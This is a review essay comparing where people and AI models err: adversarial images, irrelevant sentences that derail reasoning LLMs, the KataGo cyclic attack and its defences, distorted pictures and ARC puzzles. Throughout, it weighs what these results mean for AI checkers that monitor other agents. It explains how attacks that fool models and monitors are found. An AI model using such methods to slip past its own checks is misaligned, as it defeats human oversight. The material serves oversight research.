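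| What people chose between | Average agreement with the network | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| The network's label and a random label | 74% | 50% |
| The network's first and second choices | 62% | 50% |
| 48 labels | 10% | 2% |
| Eight images resembling television static | 29% | 12.5% |
| Nine possible misreadings of an altered digit | 16% | 11% |
| Two labels for a photograph altered in one corner | 73% | 50% |
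| Two labels for an altered three-dimensional object | 60% | 50% |

People's agreement with the network also depended on which other labels they could choose from. One network labelled a bright orange curve a volcano. When Dujmović and colleagues offered people the labels volcano, lighter, missile and table lamp, all of which suit an orange curve, people no longer favoured the network's answer. Across ten such images, agreement was 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random. People seem to have used colour and shape to rule out unlikely labels, while the network had picked one category from 1,000 with over 99% confidence.

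These experiments asked people to explain or guess a network's error, which is easier than making the same error themselves. Someone who can see why a network labeled a blob a bagel wouldn't necessarily call it a bagel. That understanding could still help a human checker work out why an AI checker passed a strange record.

### Unlimited viewing time

Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and made the alterations much smaller. They showed people two versions of the same photograph, altered in different directions, and asked which looked more like a particular category. In one experiment, participants might have to say which of two versions of an omelette photograph looked more like a cat, when one had been altered to make networks more likely to label it "cat" and the other to make them more likely to label it something else. Because both versions showed the same subject, it couldn't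 settle the question, so even a weak influence from the alterations could affect people's answers.

In three experiments of this kind, each with nearly 400 people, participants chose the picture that the networks predicted about 3 to 7 percentage points more often, on average, than the 50% expected from guessing. Larger alterations had more effect, but the preference was still detectable when no colour value had changed by more than 2 levels out of 255.

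The alterations shift people's choices only slightly. In the omelette-style experiment, people followed the smallest alterations on 52% of trials, while a network that the researchers had not used to make the pictures followed them on 85.3%. If both guessed whenever an alteration didn't affect them, the alteration decided people's answers on about 4% of trials and the network's on about 71%. When people were asked to name what was in a single altered picture, they made few mistakes even with the largest alterations, of 16 levels.

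The altered pictures shifted the judgments of people and networks in the same direction. The pictures that shifted people most also tended to shift an unseen network most, but the link was weak, with correlations of 0.13, 0.29 and 0.18 in the three experiments.

Veerabadran and colleagues think the alterations probably affect both people and networks because both respond to subtle statistical patterns in natural pictures. When they compared alterations from two network designs, people were more sensitive to those from the design that relied more on shape. These alterations tended to follow the edges of objects. The picture-recognition networks that Geirhos and colleagues compared with people, described in the first section, used the other design, which tends to rely more on texture.

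### Changes that flip people's answers

These experiments used alterations generated with normally trained networks, or with collections made up mostly of them. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used adversarially trained networks. If this training makes a network stop relying on fragile patterns, an attacker has to exploit the patterns that remain, which may be closer to the ones people use.

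Their participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose from nine categories, such as dog, frog and crab. The researchers limited the total size of each change. The largest changes, if spread evenly over the picture, would come to roughly 20 brightness levels out of 255, well below the usual difference between two natural photographs. Random changes of that size have little effect on what people see, and changes designed with an ordinary network also had little effect.

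The adversarially trained networks produced very different results. With one of them, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the researchers aimed for a particular new category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% expected by chance. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference. To be affected as much as the networks, people still needed changes about twice as large.

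It is debatable whether these people made a mistake. Elsayed and colleagues had raised this question about their own pictures and answered that people with unlimited time still saw the original object. That answer doesn't work when most people see a frog in what used to be a picture of a dog, because the altered picture may really look more like a frog. Either way, people and the adversarially trained networks respond to the same changes, which is good evidence that the two can be sensitive to similar patterns.

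More accurate networks are harder to fool, but their remaining weak points are less like people's. In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) attacked 283 networks from the previous decade with 1,000 pictures and measured the smallest change that flipped each answer. More accurate networks needed larger changes, with a correlation of 0.70 between accuracy and the size required. But the changes also fell less on the parts of the object that people use to recognise it, such as a monkey's face, with a correlation of −0.53 with accuracy.

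Training can counter this drift. Linsley and colleagues trained some networks to focus on the parts of pictures that people had marked as important. Fooling these networks took larger changes, and the changes fell on the features that people use, so a person would be more likely to notice that something was wrong with the picture.

### A sentence about cats

Text is harder to alter invisibly than images, because changing a single word can change the meaning. One approach is to leave a question unchanged and add irrelevant text. Some added text can also bypass language models' safeguards, but the effects on ordinary problem-solving are easier to compare with human distraction.

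In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for sentences that could follow any maths problem and lead a reasoning model to the wrong answer. Reasoning models are slow to test, so the team searched using DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model without extended reasoning. Another model rewrote each problem repeatedly until DeepSeek V3 got it wrong. This succeeded on 574 of 1,618 problems, and 114 of the rewritten problems also produced wrong answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Human checkers found that only about 60% of these 114 kept the original problem's meaning, and that R1's answer was wrong for about 80% of those that did, which leaves roughly 55 genuine failures.

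The researchers took three reusable sentences from these cases and added each to 225 new problems. They tested R1 and a smaller model trained on R1's answers. The table shows how many times more often each model was wrong with each sentence than without one, assuming the paper reports the results in the order it lists the sentences.

| Added sentence | DeepSeek R1 | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings | 1.7 | 1.94 |
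| "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives" | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| Wrong with any of the three | 3.0 | 2.83 |

The paper's main claim, that the sentences tripled the error rate, comes from the last row. R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, and the smaller model's from about 2.8% to 8.0%. But a problem counted as a failure if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer, so the model had three chances to fail. If R1 had an independent 1.5% chance of error each time, it would make at least one mistake in three attempts 4.4% of the time, even if the sentences had no effect. Errors tend to recur on the same hard problems, so chance probably contributed less than this, but the single-sentence results are a safer guide to the sentences' effect.

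The sentence about cats had the least effect. The paper's summary says that it more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer, but in the breakdown it made no difference to R1 and raised the smaller model's errors by about a quarter. The error counts are also small, since a rate of 1.5% is three or four problems out of 225.

The sentence that affected R1 most is an anchor, and anchors sway people too. The advice about saving could also seem relevant. When it was added to a problem about a shop owner's monthly revenue, the answer changed from $4,000 to $4,625, and a student might also wonder whether to include the savings. Only the sentence about cats is clearly irrelevant, so this experiment provides little evidence of a weakness found only in machines.

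The sentences had a clearer effect on how long the models worked. Answers became at least 1.5 times as long in 28% of cases for R1, 26.4% for OpenAI's o1, and 42.2% for the smaller model. An AI checker that slowed down like this would cost more and might run out of its allowance before finishing a record.

### Details that look as if they belong

Irrelevant details do more damage when they resemble the material needed for the answer. *DAGGER* (2026) tested models on Bengali maths problems with added distractions. The most harmful distractions were quantities belonging to someone or something other than the subject of the question. Models without extended reasoning lost up to 40.7 percentage points of accuracy (from 53.7% to 13.0% in one small model). Reasoning models lost less, 14.2 to 19.9 points, but used about five times as many tokens. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek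 V3 also changed their reasoning to use irrelevant numbers, and often reached the wrong answer.

When a reasoning model fails, it has often made the distraction part of its argument. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) studied a small Qwen reasoning model on simple arithmetic questions with irrelevant probabilities added. The model gave far more attention (the weight a model assigns to each earlier token as it writes) to the irrelevant words when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that answer questions about pictures. Reasoning models generally mentioned irrelevant objects more often than the models they were built from, and these mentions were much more common in wrong answers. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances both to discard a distraction and to build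 on it.

Stronger models make fewer mistakes on ordinary maths word problems. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025) tested models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 on 287 of them. The most recent models were nearly perfect on standard problems but still had trouble when the situation described was nonsensical or didn't fit the calculation. The paper concludes that the models have mastered a superficial method of solving word problems.

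### Are people distracted by the same things?

Rajeev and colleagues write that people would ignore their added sentences, but they tested only models. Psychologists have good evidence that irrelevant material hurts human problem-solving. According to cognitive load theory, people do worse as a problem gets harder in itself (intrinsic load) or as its presentation gets more cluttered or confusing (extraneous load).

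Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, built matching tests for models, changing only how each problem was presented. They ran the tests on five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. In maths, extra problems placed around the target did little harm unless they looked similar to it and needed a different operation. Similar distractions did the most harm when models had to work out a hidden rule from examples, because each distraction suggested a rival rule. They did no harm when the names in the question clearly showed which passage to use.

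The way a problem was presented could affect accuracy even when it contained nothing irrelevant. Shuffling the sentences within each maths problem lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 76.3%, and mixing the sentences of different problems together lowered it to 55.1%. Giving the models a second task, such as counting a keyword, lowered maths accuracy by 6.1 points.

These results have the same direction as the human ones, but Gupta and colleagues took the human results from earlier psychology research and didn't give their own problems to people, so they can't show whether people and models fail on the same items. A direct test would give both the same problems, with and without the same distractions, and calculate the error correlation on the problems where a distraction caused mistakes. It would also need to record how long people spent, since an unhurried person can reread a problem and cross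 out what doesn't matter.

Whether a distraction misleads both people and models may depend on its type. Both may well confuse the quantity they need with a similar one. For example, an agent's record that mentions an approved transfer of 4,000 dollars beside an unapproved one for the same amount could mislead a tired reviewer as easily as an AI checker. A sentence that an attacker found by trying thousands of variations on a model is less likely to mislead both, because the attacker keeps whatever fools that model and never tests it on people.

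## The Go strategy that beats superhuman programs

Searching for inputs that make a model fail also works on programs that play games better than any person. The best-studied case is KataGo, which plays the board game Go. Researchers trained an opponent that lost to human novices but beat KataGo in 97% of games. The opponent wins by steering KataGo into a kind of position that KataGo misjudges but amateur players handle easily.

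### Go and KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones don't move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes its stones. A group that encloses two separate empty points is safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once. Much of the skill is in judging which groups can survive. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

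KataGo, published in 2019, learned by playing millions of games against itself. Its neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. KataGo then searches ahead from the most promising moves. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimated that KataGo plays like a weak professional with no search and better than any human beyond 128 visits. At 512 visits they rated it at about 4,500, against 3,845 for the best human player at the time. With that gap, KataGo would be expected to win about 98 of 100 games.

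The best human players still need a head start against KataGo. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one, as 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin had a two-stone handicap worth about 17 points and five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. He won the second game by playing steadily to protect that lead. The attacking program that Wang and colleagues trained beat KataGo without a handicap.

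### Training an opponent to find weak points

A program that trains only against itself meets only opponents that play as it does. In work first posted in 2022, Wang and colleagues instead trained a new program on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. They used only the new program's moves as training data, so it learned to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When the new program looked ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies by running KataGo's network. It could give the network any position and read the output, but it had no access to the numbers inside. During games it could only place stones or pass, like any player.

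The attacker began with random play and would have lost every game against the full-strength KataGo. The researchers therefore started it against early, weak versions and moved it up to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

The first attacker exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It took one corner and scattered stones elsewhere. KataGo, playing without search, passed as if it had already won. The attacker then passed too and won, because its scattered stones denied KataGo most of its territory. Human players would normally agree to remove such stones before counting, but KataGo had trained under rules that leave them on the board. When the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

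They repeated the training against this protected version and got a different attacker, which uses a method now called the cyclic attack. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

### A ring inside a ring

A Go expert on the team analysed one of the attacker's games, in which it played White against KataGo with 1,600 visits. White opened so poorly that KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. At move 20 White began building a small square group in one quarter of the board. By normal judgement this group was already lost. KataGo surrounded it, and the surrounding stones joined into a closed loop.

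From move 74, White slowly surrounded the loop of black stones, which had a few white stones inside it. Until White's move 189, KataGo could have saved the loop with a simple move that the expert thought even someone with a few months' experience might find. It played elsewhere, lost the loop, and so lost the game.

In most of these games, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. The table shows the attacker's win rate as KataGo's search increased.

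| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures are imprecise, since 36 wins in 50 games is compatible with a true win rate of about 58% to 84%. More search clearly helps, but 10 million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The researchers also chose five positions from games KataGo had lost, each the last point at which it could still have won, and allowed it a billion visits. It picked a losing move in all five.

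### Other programs and human players

The attacker had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the attacker was still predicting its opponents' moves with KataGo's network, and even the best human players almost never beat these programs.

People applied the strategy to other Go programs much more successfully than the attacker did. The team's Go expert, Kellin Pelrine, learned it by studying the attacker's games and played without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team and then the strongest program available on the public Go server KGS. Pelrine also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat virtually anyone.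 Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero too, with 100,000 visits each. Other people have since used the attack against more programs, including ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt.

The attacker does badly against ordinary people. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. It then played more than 2,300 games on KGS over a month and ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's level. It used KataGo's network to predict human replies, which may have handicapped it, but the researchers doubt that a better model of people would have helped much. The results are therefore circular, as in rock-paper-scissors, with the attacker beating KataGo, KataGo beating professionals, and novices beating the attacker.

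### Why KataGo misjudges a ring

The ring itself seems to cause the mistake. Wang and colleagues took a position with a ring and changed the colour of one stone, which broke the ring. The change moved the score by at most one point and didn't affect the safety of any group or the best next moves. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently.

KataGo's developer gave a likely reason in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the later defences. Rings rarely form when KataGo plays itself, so it has had little practice with them, and its knowledge of ordinary groups doesn't transfer well. There are also a huge number of kinds of ring, which differ in size, the state of the group inside and how many liberties each side has. An attacker needs to find only one or two kinds that KataGo gets wrong.

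People rarely see such rings either, but they can still handle them, probably because they can trace the stones around the loop and count its liberties. This method works for a group of any shape.

### Three defences

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three ways of removing the weakness. They chose Go because it should be an easy place to start. The programs are far stronger than people, an attacker can make only legal moves, and even novices can learn the defence against the known attack.

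KataGo's developer had already begun the first defence in December 2022, starting about 0.08% of training games from hand-picked positions with rings. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. A comment on *Go has been un-solved* reported that KataGo's judgement of many such positions changed dramatically within two months. By May 2023 the original attacker was losing nearly every game. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues repeated the test on versions of KataGo with more than twice as much training on these positions.

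For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training. In each round, KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker, and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo's convolutional network processes the board through small neighbourhoods, so it might miss a loop that runs across the whole board. They trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can directly relate any part of the board to any other. They estimate that it reaches the level of the best human players at 32,768 visits.

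The table shows how new or further-trained attackers did against each defence. The last column gives the attacker's training as a share of the defended program's.

| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's wins | Training share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| The same | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
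| The same | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| The same | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

None of the defences withstood the new attackers, but the first two made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. The nine rounds also weakened KataGo in ordinary play, where the undefended version beat the defended one in 66% of games at 4,096 visits. The vision transformer had little training by KataGo's standards, which is why its attacker won so often. The original attacker, which had never played a transformer, still won 2.5% of its games against it at 512 visits, so the convolutional design can't be the whole cause of the weakness.

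In the "gift" attack, which doesn't involve rings, KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones, predicting that it can capture one back. But the attacker has arranged the board so that a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. According to the developer's comment on *Beyond the Board*, similar shapes are common and nearly always harmless, so the network seems to have learned to ignore the rule.

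Tseng and colleagues write that an amateur could defend against all of these attacks virtually 100% of the time. They base this on how simple the right moves are, such as capturing the small inner group before the ring is in danger.

### Since 2024

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, mixed the two types of network. They played the original attacker 30 times from each of 24 positions that already contained rings. The attacker won 70.44% of games against a purely convolutional network and 23.91% against the mixed one. The mixed network seems to judge rings better, but the attacker had no chance to adapt, as in the tests that KataGo's first defence had passed. The networks were also small and had learned from human games rather than self-play.

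KataGo has kept improving, and the update log on its training site lists strong new networks in March and April 2026. No one seems to have published a test of a newly trained attacker against them, so the results above may not hold for the current program.

### What the case means for checking AI

A very strong program can have a weakness that doesn't show in its average results. KataGo was rated far above any human while it was losing to this attacker, and further training raised its rating without removing the weakness. Someone choosing an AI checker by its average accuracy could miss a similar weakness.

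People can see the danger to the ring once they look at it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before, though professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019. The test that Tseng and colleagues use for whether a program is as robust as people also leaves out the work of finding the weakness. They imagine an all-knowing observer who picks the critical moment for an ordinary skilled player to take over, so the player doesn't have to find it. A person checking thousands of records of an AI agent's work has no such observer, and could miss misconduct that would be obvious if someone pointed to the right page.

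Programs built by different teams also shared the weakness, much as an altered image that fools one network often fools another. A second Go program would therefore have been a poor safeguard for the first. But the open-source programs had all learned through self-play in a similar way, and Tseng and colleagues consider this a likely cause of the weakness now that the transformer has failed too.

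The comparison with AI checkers has limits because Go programs are not language models. KataGo learned from its own games rather than from human writing, so it had less opportunity to pick up human ways of judging a position. An AI checker might share more of people's concepts and mistakes.

KataGo's misjudgment of the black ring also becomes obvious when White captures it, and the final score gives the researchers a clear result to train on. By contrast, misconduct in an AI agent's work may have no visible consequence, so a checker that approved it might never be corrected.

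## Unfamiliar pictures and puzzles

KataGo misjudged rings of stones because they were rare in its training. An AI checker would be in a similar position if another AI misbehaved in a way the checker's training data did not contain. Researchers call such unfamiliar material "out-of-distribution" and have mostly used distorted photographs and abstract puzzles to compare how people and models handle it. People and models share some mistakes on both. On photographs, their mistakes usually overlap less than those of two people, and the overlap tends to shrink as the distortion gets worse.

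### A difficulty scale built from people's mistakes

Researchers can say which pictures are unfamiliar to a model because it learned from a definite set, but people have no such set. The settings used to distort pictures don't provide a common scale either, because nobody can say how much blur is equivalent to a given amount of noise. Xu and colleagues therefore ranked distortions by how much they lowered people's accuracy. Their data came from a public benchmark called model-vs-human, in which people glimpsed photographs and sorted them into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. The benchmark's designers had distorted photographs with blur, noise, lower contrast and other changes, usually at several strengths.

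Each distortion at each strength gets a score:

Δ = (l<sub>d</sub> − l<sub>u</sub>) / s<sub>u</sub>

Here l = ln(a / (1 − a)) is the logit of a person's accuracy a. Logits spread out accuracies that bunch together near 0% and 100%. The average logit is l<sub>d</sub> on the distorted pictures and l<sub>u</sub> on undistorted ones, and s<sub>u</sub> is the standard deviation on undistorted pictures, which measures how much results normally vary.

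On undistorted pictures, the average logit was 2.14, equivalent to an accuracy of about 89%, and the standard deviation was 0.28. A distortion would therefore score about −2.7 if it cut everyone's accuracy to 80%, −7.6 if it cut it to 50%, and −17.3 if it left people guessing among the 16 categories.

Xu and colleagues then looked for clusters in the scores and found that four described them best:

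- The reference range contains undistorted and very lightly distorted pictures.
- In the near range, people's accuracy is moderately lower.
- In the far range, accuracy falls much further, at a different rate for each kind of distortion.
- In the extreme range, people do no better than guessing.

Eleven of the 65 distorted conditions were in the extreme range. Another seven, including turning a photograph on its side, had no detectable effect on people.

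### Near, far and extreme distortion

In the near range, any two people tended to miss the same pictures, and error consistency (κ) between them was similar for most distortions. They also often gave the same wrong answer, which suggests that a mild distortion can mislead several people into the same mistake.

In the far range, κ between people stayed very high when the contrast was low, because people agreed on which pictures they could make out. They rarely gave the same wrong answer for the others, though. κ fell most for heavy blur and for pictures reduced to their fine detail. It was lowest in the extreme range, as expected when people are guessing.

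Xu and colleagues tested 31 models from three families. The convolutional networks and vision transformers, the two designs that Tseng and colleagues compared in Go, had learned from labelled pictures, while the vision-language models had learned from pictures paired with text. Xu and colleagues ranked the models by each one's agreement with people, divided by people's agreement with each other.

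| Range | People with people | Models with people | Closest to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | High for most distortions | Lower for almost every model | Vision-language models and convolutional networks |
| Far | Very high for low contrast, much lower for heavy blur | Usually lower again, and close to zero for convolutional networks on blurred or noisy pictures | Vision-language models and vision transformers |
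| Extreme | Lowest | Left out, because people were guessing | None |

The convolutional networks resembled people on mildly distorted pictures but not on badly distorted ones. They are the most useful case for anyone choosing a checker, because measuring overlap on ordinary cases would not have predicted this change. Xu and colleagues suggest that it happens because the networks rely heavily on texture, while people rely on shape. In a clear picture, texture and shape usually indicate the same object, so the networks and people give similar answers. Severe distortion destroys texture before it destroys the rough outline, and the networks' answers then differ from people's.

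Vision transformers, by contrast, were generally more accurate than convolutional networks on undistorted pictures but overlapped least with people in the near range.

The ranking of families calls for some caution. Klein and colleagues reanalysed earlier results from the same benchmark, which compared 52 models with a handful of people per distortion. The gap between people and machines held up, but many of the differences between individual models were small enough to be noise. Comparing whole families is safer, but families also differ in their training data, which may explain the differences between them better than design does.

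### Giving a model a blurrier picture

Part of the gap between people and models comes from what each of them sees. Imagen, a Google image generator that researchers had adapted to classify pictures, had the most human-like errors on record. The usual explanation was that learning to generate pictures had taught it to see as people do. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) notes that Imagen also shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. Wolff and colleagues blurred the benchmark's pictures before giving them to OpenCLIP, an ordinary vision-language model, without retraining it.

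| | κ with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 0.43 | 72% |
| ViT-22B, a very large vision transformer | 0.26 | 80% |
| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 78% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP with blurred pictures | 0.37 | 72% |
| OpenCLIP with a filter fitted to match people | 0.38 | 73% |

Blurring took OpenCLIP past Imagen and halved the remaining gap to the human figure. The last row probably overstates the improvement a little, because the researchers fitted the filter to the same pictures they tested it on. The simple blur is more convincing, and it has a physical explanation. People in the benchmark saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, and at that speed the eye and the first stages of visual processing lose most fine detail. The best blur closely matched that known loss. Some errors that had seemed to reflect a different way of seeing therefore came from the model's sharper view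 of the pictures.

The table also shows a trade-off between accuracy and κ. Wolff and colleagues calculated that the highest κ any model could reach with the people in this benchmark is 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%. Above that accuracy, the maximum κ falls, reaching 0 for a perfect model. They argue that a machine more accurate than people must use features that people do not.

That last step is open to doubt, because a person with more time would also be more accurate than these participants and would share fewer of their errors. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), people with unlimited viewing time clearly beat five leading vision networks at naming objects turned to odd angles. Even when people had only 40 milliseconds, they and the networks made different errors. Those networks are several years old, but nearly all of the human data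 on distorted pictures comes from people with little viewing time, so an unhurried human checker might overlap with models less than these figures suggest.

### Silhouettes and the newest models

The models in these comparisons were mostly specialised vision systems. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, included 23 commercial models, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They showed 80 black silhouettes of objects, with no texture or inner detail, to 45 models and compared their answers with published answers from ten people. Of the models, 34 were more accurate than the average person, but only four matched the average κ between two people.

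| | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.489 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85.1% | 0.493 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 0.478 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.7% | 0.389 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.5% | 0.319 |

These figures show that, on silhouettes, some models now come close to people's agreement with each other, which updates Xu and colleagues' conclusion that none do. Accuracy doesn't explain which models do, because GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 are both far more accurate than people but have very different values of κ. Athreya and Malladi attribute the difference to how companies train their models, though they could not examine the training.

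The ranking of the models is uncertain, because κ is imprecise even with 400 items and this test had 80. The drop from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 could partly be chance. κ between pairs of people also ranged from 0.150 to 0.812, so being as consistent as two people are with each other is a loose standard.

Athreya and Malladi treat a high κ as good because they want models that can stand in for human viewers of charts. For a checker working beside a person, a high κ is a bad sign. On these silhouettes, Claude Opus 4.6 would be a worse checker to pair with a person than Claude Opus 4.8, although the two are almost equally accurate.

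### Distortions that are new to the models

Heavy blur is hard for people, but a model trained on billions of web pictures has already encountered it. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a huge public collection of web pictures, and easily found examples resembling the blur, noise and compression in an older robustness test. They then invented six distortions that would rarely occur online. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of small photographs, and another covers it with stickers cut from unrelated pictures.

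The researchers showed the distorted pictures to 19 people, for 2.5 seconds per picture, and to 58 models. The table gives accuracy averaged over five strengths of each distortion.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Glitches (shifted strips and colours) | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
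| Overlaid geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |

A few years earlier, people had easily beaten models on distorted pictures. Here the best models matched the best person on three distortions and did much better on the other three. In one distortion, stickers covered about 92% of the object at the greatest strength. Li and colleagues think some models still answered correctly by using bits of background visible between the stickers, which people seem unable to do.

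The overlap in errors was modest. Li and colleagues give κ between models and people as 0.15 to 0.45 beside their chart, but as 0 to 0.4 in their discussion of it. Both ranges are about the same as those earlier studies found for older models and more familiar distortions. So the models had become much more accurate, but their mistakes were no more like people's, and the new distortions didn't clearly reduce the overlap. Each person saw different pictures, so we can't tell from the experiment how far two people would have agreed. Without that figure, it is hard to judge how low 0.15 or 0.45 is.

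### One puzzle and a tempting wrong rule

Unlike pictures of dogs and boats, which test recognition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) tests whether a solver can work out a rule from examples. Each puzzle usually gives two to five pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule transforms the first grid into the second in every pair. The solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid, filling in the answer cell by cell.

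In the puzzle with the code b230c067, each grid contains several shapes, all but one of them alike. The rule is to colour the odd shape red and the rest blue. A simplified version in a single row, with O and X standing for the shapes, shows how people go wrong:

| | Shapes | Correct colours | "Rightmost shape is red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | O O X | blue, blue, red | blue, blue, red |
| Example 2 | O O X | blue, blue, red | blue, blue, red |
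| Example 3 | O X O | blue, red, blue | blue, blue, red |
| Test | X O O | red, blue, blue | blue, blue, red |

The most common wrong answer to the real puzzle fits the rule that the rightmost shape is red. That rule works for two of the three examples but fails on the third, so checking all three would have ruled it out.

### Turning wrong answers into programs

The example comes from *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, published in November 2026. Solim LeGris and colleagues started with more than 1,700 people's answers to 800 ARC puzzles and asked what rule could have produced each wrong answer. After removing likely misclicks, blank grids and copies of grids already on the screen, they had 6,261 different wrong answers.

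For each puzzle they also had a short program that applies the correct rule, written in a small programming language made for ARC. They gave a language model this program and one person's wrong answer, and asked it to change a few lines so that the program produced that answer. They then ran each edited program and kept it as a possible explanation of the error only if its output matched the wrong answer.

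The method found a program for 49% of the wrong attempts. On average, the simplest successful version changed fewer than three lines. So people who got a puzzle wrong had often followed a definite rule close to the right one.

The recovered rules had three features in common:

- **They were simpler.** On the 400 puzzles with programs written by hand, the wrong programs were 19.1% shorter than the correct ones. The method itself tends to shorten programs, so the researchers also ran it on correct answers, where the programs came out 5.2% shorter. The difference of 13.9 points is their estimate of people's own simplification.
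- **They often explained only part of the evidence.** About 21% of the modelled errors came from rules that fitted some of a puzzle's examples but not all, like the rule about the rightmost shape. On the same 400 puzzles, 41% of these partial rules fitted the first example or examples on the screen, and 17% fitted the last.
- **They used the wrong feature.** In 45% of the modelled errors, a person performed the right operation but based it on the wrong property, such as a shape's position instead of its oddness. No other recognised category reached 12%, though 22% of errors fitted no category.

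LeGris and colleagues connect these results to satisficing, or settling for an answer that seems good enough. The pattern with early examples fits this idea, since a person may find a rule that works for them and stop checking. The pattern could also arise because puzzle designers put the simplest examples first.

### The models' wrong answers

LeGris and colleagues repeated the analysis on two reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, running the second at three levels of reasoning effort. Each version answered the 400 puzzles ten times. On average, a single attempt by a person was right about 60% of the time.

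| | Accuracy | Extra shortening of the wrong rules | Errors from the wrong feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 11.9% | 63.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 18.6% | 61.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 23.3% | 49.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 29.3% | 42.6% |

The models oversimplified too, and did so more when they reasoned less. Using the wrong feature was their most common error at every level, as it was for people. They also adopted rules that fitted only some of the examples, and such rules accounted for 40% of Qwen's modelled errors. Only GPT-OSS-120B at high effort shared people's tendency to fit the earliest examples.

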